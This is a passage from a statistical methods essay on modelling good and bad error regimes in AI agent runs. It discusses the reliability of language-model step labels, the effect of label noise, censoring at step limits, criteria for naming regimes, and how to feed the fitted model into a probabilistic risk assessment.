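If both error rates were 100 times lower, the same 20,000 steps would contain only one or two errors, too few for any method to estimate regimes. Collecting 100 times as many steps would restore the 136 errors but not the clusters, because the number of error pairs in a given number of steps falls with the square of the error rate. In the original example, about 37 pairs of errors arise because both errors fall in the same spell. Getting 37 such pairs at the lower rates would take 200 million steps, or two million runs.

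### Signals other than errors

Slow steps, repeated tool calls and other intermediate signals occur far more often than errors. If they depend on the regime, the analyst can use them to detect when the regime changes and to estimate dwell times and switching probabilities.

The signals can't replace observed errors, though. Even if they identified the regime perfectly, a single error in the bad regime's 2,000 steps would give a 95% interval for that regime's error rate of 0.000013 to 0.0028, a factor of more than 200.

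The bigger risk is that the signals identify regimes that have nothing to do with errors. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various methods predict failure from a growing part of a run's record. The results varied, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.82 on software tasks and between 0.54 and 0.65 on customer service tasks. Some of the apparent signal may reflect run size. On finished software runs, features describing how steps depend on each other raised the AUROC by 0.147 when the researchers adjusted for size with a straight line, but the gain disappeared when they used a flexible curve.

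A sensible test is to fit the regimes to the signals alone, without the errors, and then check whether the errors are concentrated in one regime. Ashwood and colleagues did something similar with the mice's response times. The test is circular if the same event counts as both a signal and an error, so if a labeller treats every failed tool call as an error, tool failures can't also serve as an independent signal.

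### How accurate are automated labels?

Having people label 20,000 steps would be expensive, so most researchers would use a language model. Studies of such labels often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected if both labellers chose at random with their usual frequencies. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

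*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the best step-by-step data. Two experts labelled each of 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect, and they agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. The best of 20 language models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the experts' final labels on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. The strongest models tended to label too many steps as correct. The human labels are also somewhat uncertain, because the experts could see suggestions from three language models. A separate group that labelled steps without seeing suggestions matched the original labels on 84% of steps.

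These labels have a bigger problem for regime models. Once an agent makes a mistake, Fan and colleagues' rule marks every later step that depends on it as incorrect, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. That is reasonable for judging a run's progress, but it turns one mistake into a long spell of errors. A hidden Markov model would find a persistent bad regime that the labelling rule had created. The labels in the proposed design therefore mark only new mistakes.

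Newer language models don't clearly solve the problem. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and two people judged which of 17 kinds of error each run contained. The model agreed with the people on 88.0% of these decisions, but kappa was only 0.538. Its average F1 score against the two people was 0.608, higher than the 0.548 between the people themselves, so the error definitions may be as much of a problem as the model.

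Labellers disagree more when they have to name a single step. In *ReCast* (2026), three leading language models agreed unanimously on the root cause of 766 out of 1,496 failed runs, and people had to review 384. *FALAT* (2026), which follows the dependencies between steps, found the annotated step in 46% of one set of failed runs and 29% of another.

Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models for the first mistake in each run. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer in 21 of 57 runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed in 52, but they are closely related, so their agreement is weak evidence that their answers are right. Both newer models reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, using the same definition, each reported a mistake in at most one of the ten, though a successful run can contain a real mistake.

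Shen and colleagues also restarted the agent many times from just before and just after the labelled steps. At 64 of 95 labelled steps, the agent's success rate didn't fall. This is a serious problem for finding the cause of a failure, but it matters less here because an agent can recover from a non-fatal error without any loss. The measurement is also noisy. With 16 restarts on each side and a success rate near 50%, a real drop of 10 percentage points would be missed about a third of the time.

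### What wrong labels do to the fit

Suppose a labeller catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of sound steps. In the running example it flags about 109 real errors and 199 sound steps. The apparent error rates are 0.0116 in the good regime and 0.0495 in the bad one, a ratio of about 4 instead of 25. The gain from fitting two regimes drops from about 19 to less than 3, so the experimenter would need about seven times as many runs to get the same evidence. If the labeller missed 20% of errors but made no false flags, the gain would still be about 12.

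When errors are rare, false flags do far more damage than missed errors. They also take less work to fix, since people need to check only the 308 flagged steps. The planted errors give a rough estimate of how many errors the labeller misses, though the errors agents make themselves may be harder to spot.

These figures assume that the labeller's mistakes are scattered at random. If it misunderstands the task and flags ten sound steps in a row, it creates a false bad spell. Judging each step in isolation would avoid this but lose too much context. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge that saw one screenshot at a time wrongly passed 188 criteria, while a judge that saw the whole run wrongly passed 79. But a judge that sees how the run ended may mark down steps in hindsight. A reasonable compromise is to show the judge only the run up to the step in question, in a separate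 query for each step, and to have an unrelated model repeat part of the work.

### Model updates and the ends of runs

A company may update a model without changing its name. If the new version makes more errors, every later run goes worse, and the analyst may mistake this for a regime that lasts for weeks. Using a fixed version avoids the problem. If none is available, every batch contains the same tasks, so the analyst can add a separate term for each batch to the log-odds. If an apparent regime change always falls between two batches, it is probably a model update.

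Step limits do little harm if the likelihood treats them as censoring. In Shen and colleagues' data, 8% of runs reached the limit of 100 steps. Leaving these runs out would be a mistake because they are the longest. The counting method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* can still underestimate the chances of success and failure when many runs are censored. An agent that knows its limit may also rush near the end, so the log includes the number of steps left. Shen and colleagues checked for a related effect by restarting some runs with the full 100 steps instead of only the steps remaining.

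Runs that the agent ends itself are harder to model. The weakest model in Fan and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. Suppose the agent in the running example ends a run with probability 0.01 per step in the good regime and 0.05 in the bad one. Among the runs still going, the bad regime's share settles at 7.5% instead of 10%, and the average error rate settles at 0.0056 instead of 0.0068. The agent seems more reliable only because it quits more often in the bad regime. The matrix $H$ is included to correct for this.

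### When a regime may take a mode's name

In CREAM, "opportunistic control" means that surface features or habit govern the next action. A high error rate doesn't show what governed an agent's actions, so it isn't enough to give a fitted regime that name. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues check whether their regimes persist and differ in success rate. Those are good tests of whether a regime is useful, but they don't identify the behaviour behind it.

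Under the proposed rule, a regime keeps a neutral label, such as "regime 2", until independent annotation supports a name. Two annotators read stretches of held-out runs and assign each a mode from written definitions, without seeing the error labels or the fitted regimes. Before a regime is named, the annotators must first agree with each other, and their modes must then match the fitted regimes.

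Raw agreement between the fitted regimes and an annotator's labels isn't enough to justify calling the bad regime "opportunistic". If that regime covers 10% of steps and the annotator labels a random 10% of steps opportunistic, the two sets of labels match on 82% of steps, but kappa is zero. With the same 10% rates, 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.67, which seems a reasonable minimum for using the name.

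Current annotation is well short of that. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared a person's labels with a language model's on 56 steps from eight runs. Kappa was 0.43 for whether a step involved retrieval, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The sample is tiny, but the low agreement on planning matters because planning is what separates tactical from opportunistic control.

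If the annotators agree, the analyst can add the mode they assigned to the log-odds as another measured condition. If the hidden regimes then no longer improve the held-out predictions, the mode accounts for them. If they still improve the predictions, the mode accounts for only part of what the regimes capture, as winter weather did for the accidents in Indiana.

### Using the model in a risk assessment

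A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often serious accidents happen. It starts from an event that could lead to harm and multiplies its frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails. For an AI agent, the regime model can supply the frequency of the starting event.

Suppose a company gives an agent 12,000 jobs a year, and the first error ruins a job. Of these jobs, 80% take 10 steps and 20% take 100. This is the operational profile. The survival curves of the running example give these chances of a ruined job:

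| Regime at the start | 10-step job | 100-step job | Average job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.5% | 40.5% | 10.9% |
| Stationary mix | 6.0% | 42.5% | 13.3% |
| Bad | 29.1% | 60.9% | 35.5% |

If every job starts in the good regime, about 1,300 are ruined each year. If a reviewer misses 5% of ruined jobs and one in 100 of the missed ones causes a serious loss, the company should expect 0.65 serious losses a year. If the profile were reversed, with 80% long jobs, it would expect 2.0.

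The estimate should include the uncertainty of the fit. If the data are consistent with any probability from 0.005 to 0.02 of entering the bad regime, the expected number of losses ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 a year. Bayesian sampling lets the analyst account for the uncertainty in all parameters at once. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also distinguish a new session from one already under way, and for a session under way they start from the current estimate of the regime. In the example, a monitor that assigns probability 1 to the bad regime should more than triple its risk estimate for the next job.

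If the reviewer shares the agent's regimes, the assessment needs a separate miss rate for each regime instead of a single 5%. It also has to use the profile of the jobs the agent will do. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues average over separate domains, such as reasoning and coding, and note that their overall figure doesn't cover sessions that switch between domains. A company whose agent switches between kinds of work in one conversation would need test runs that also switch.
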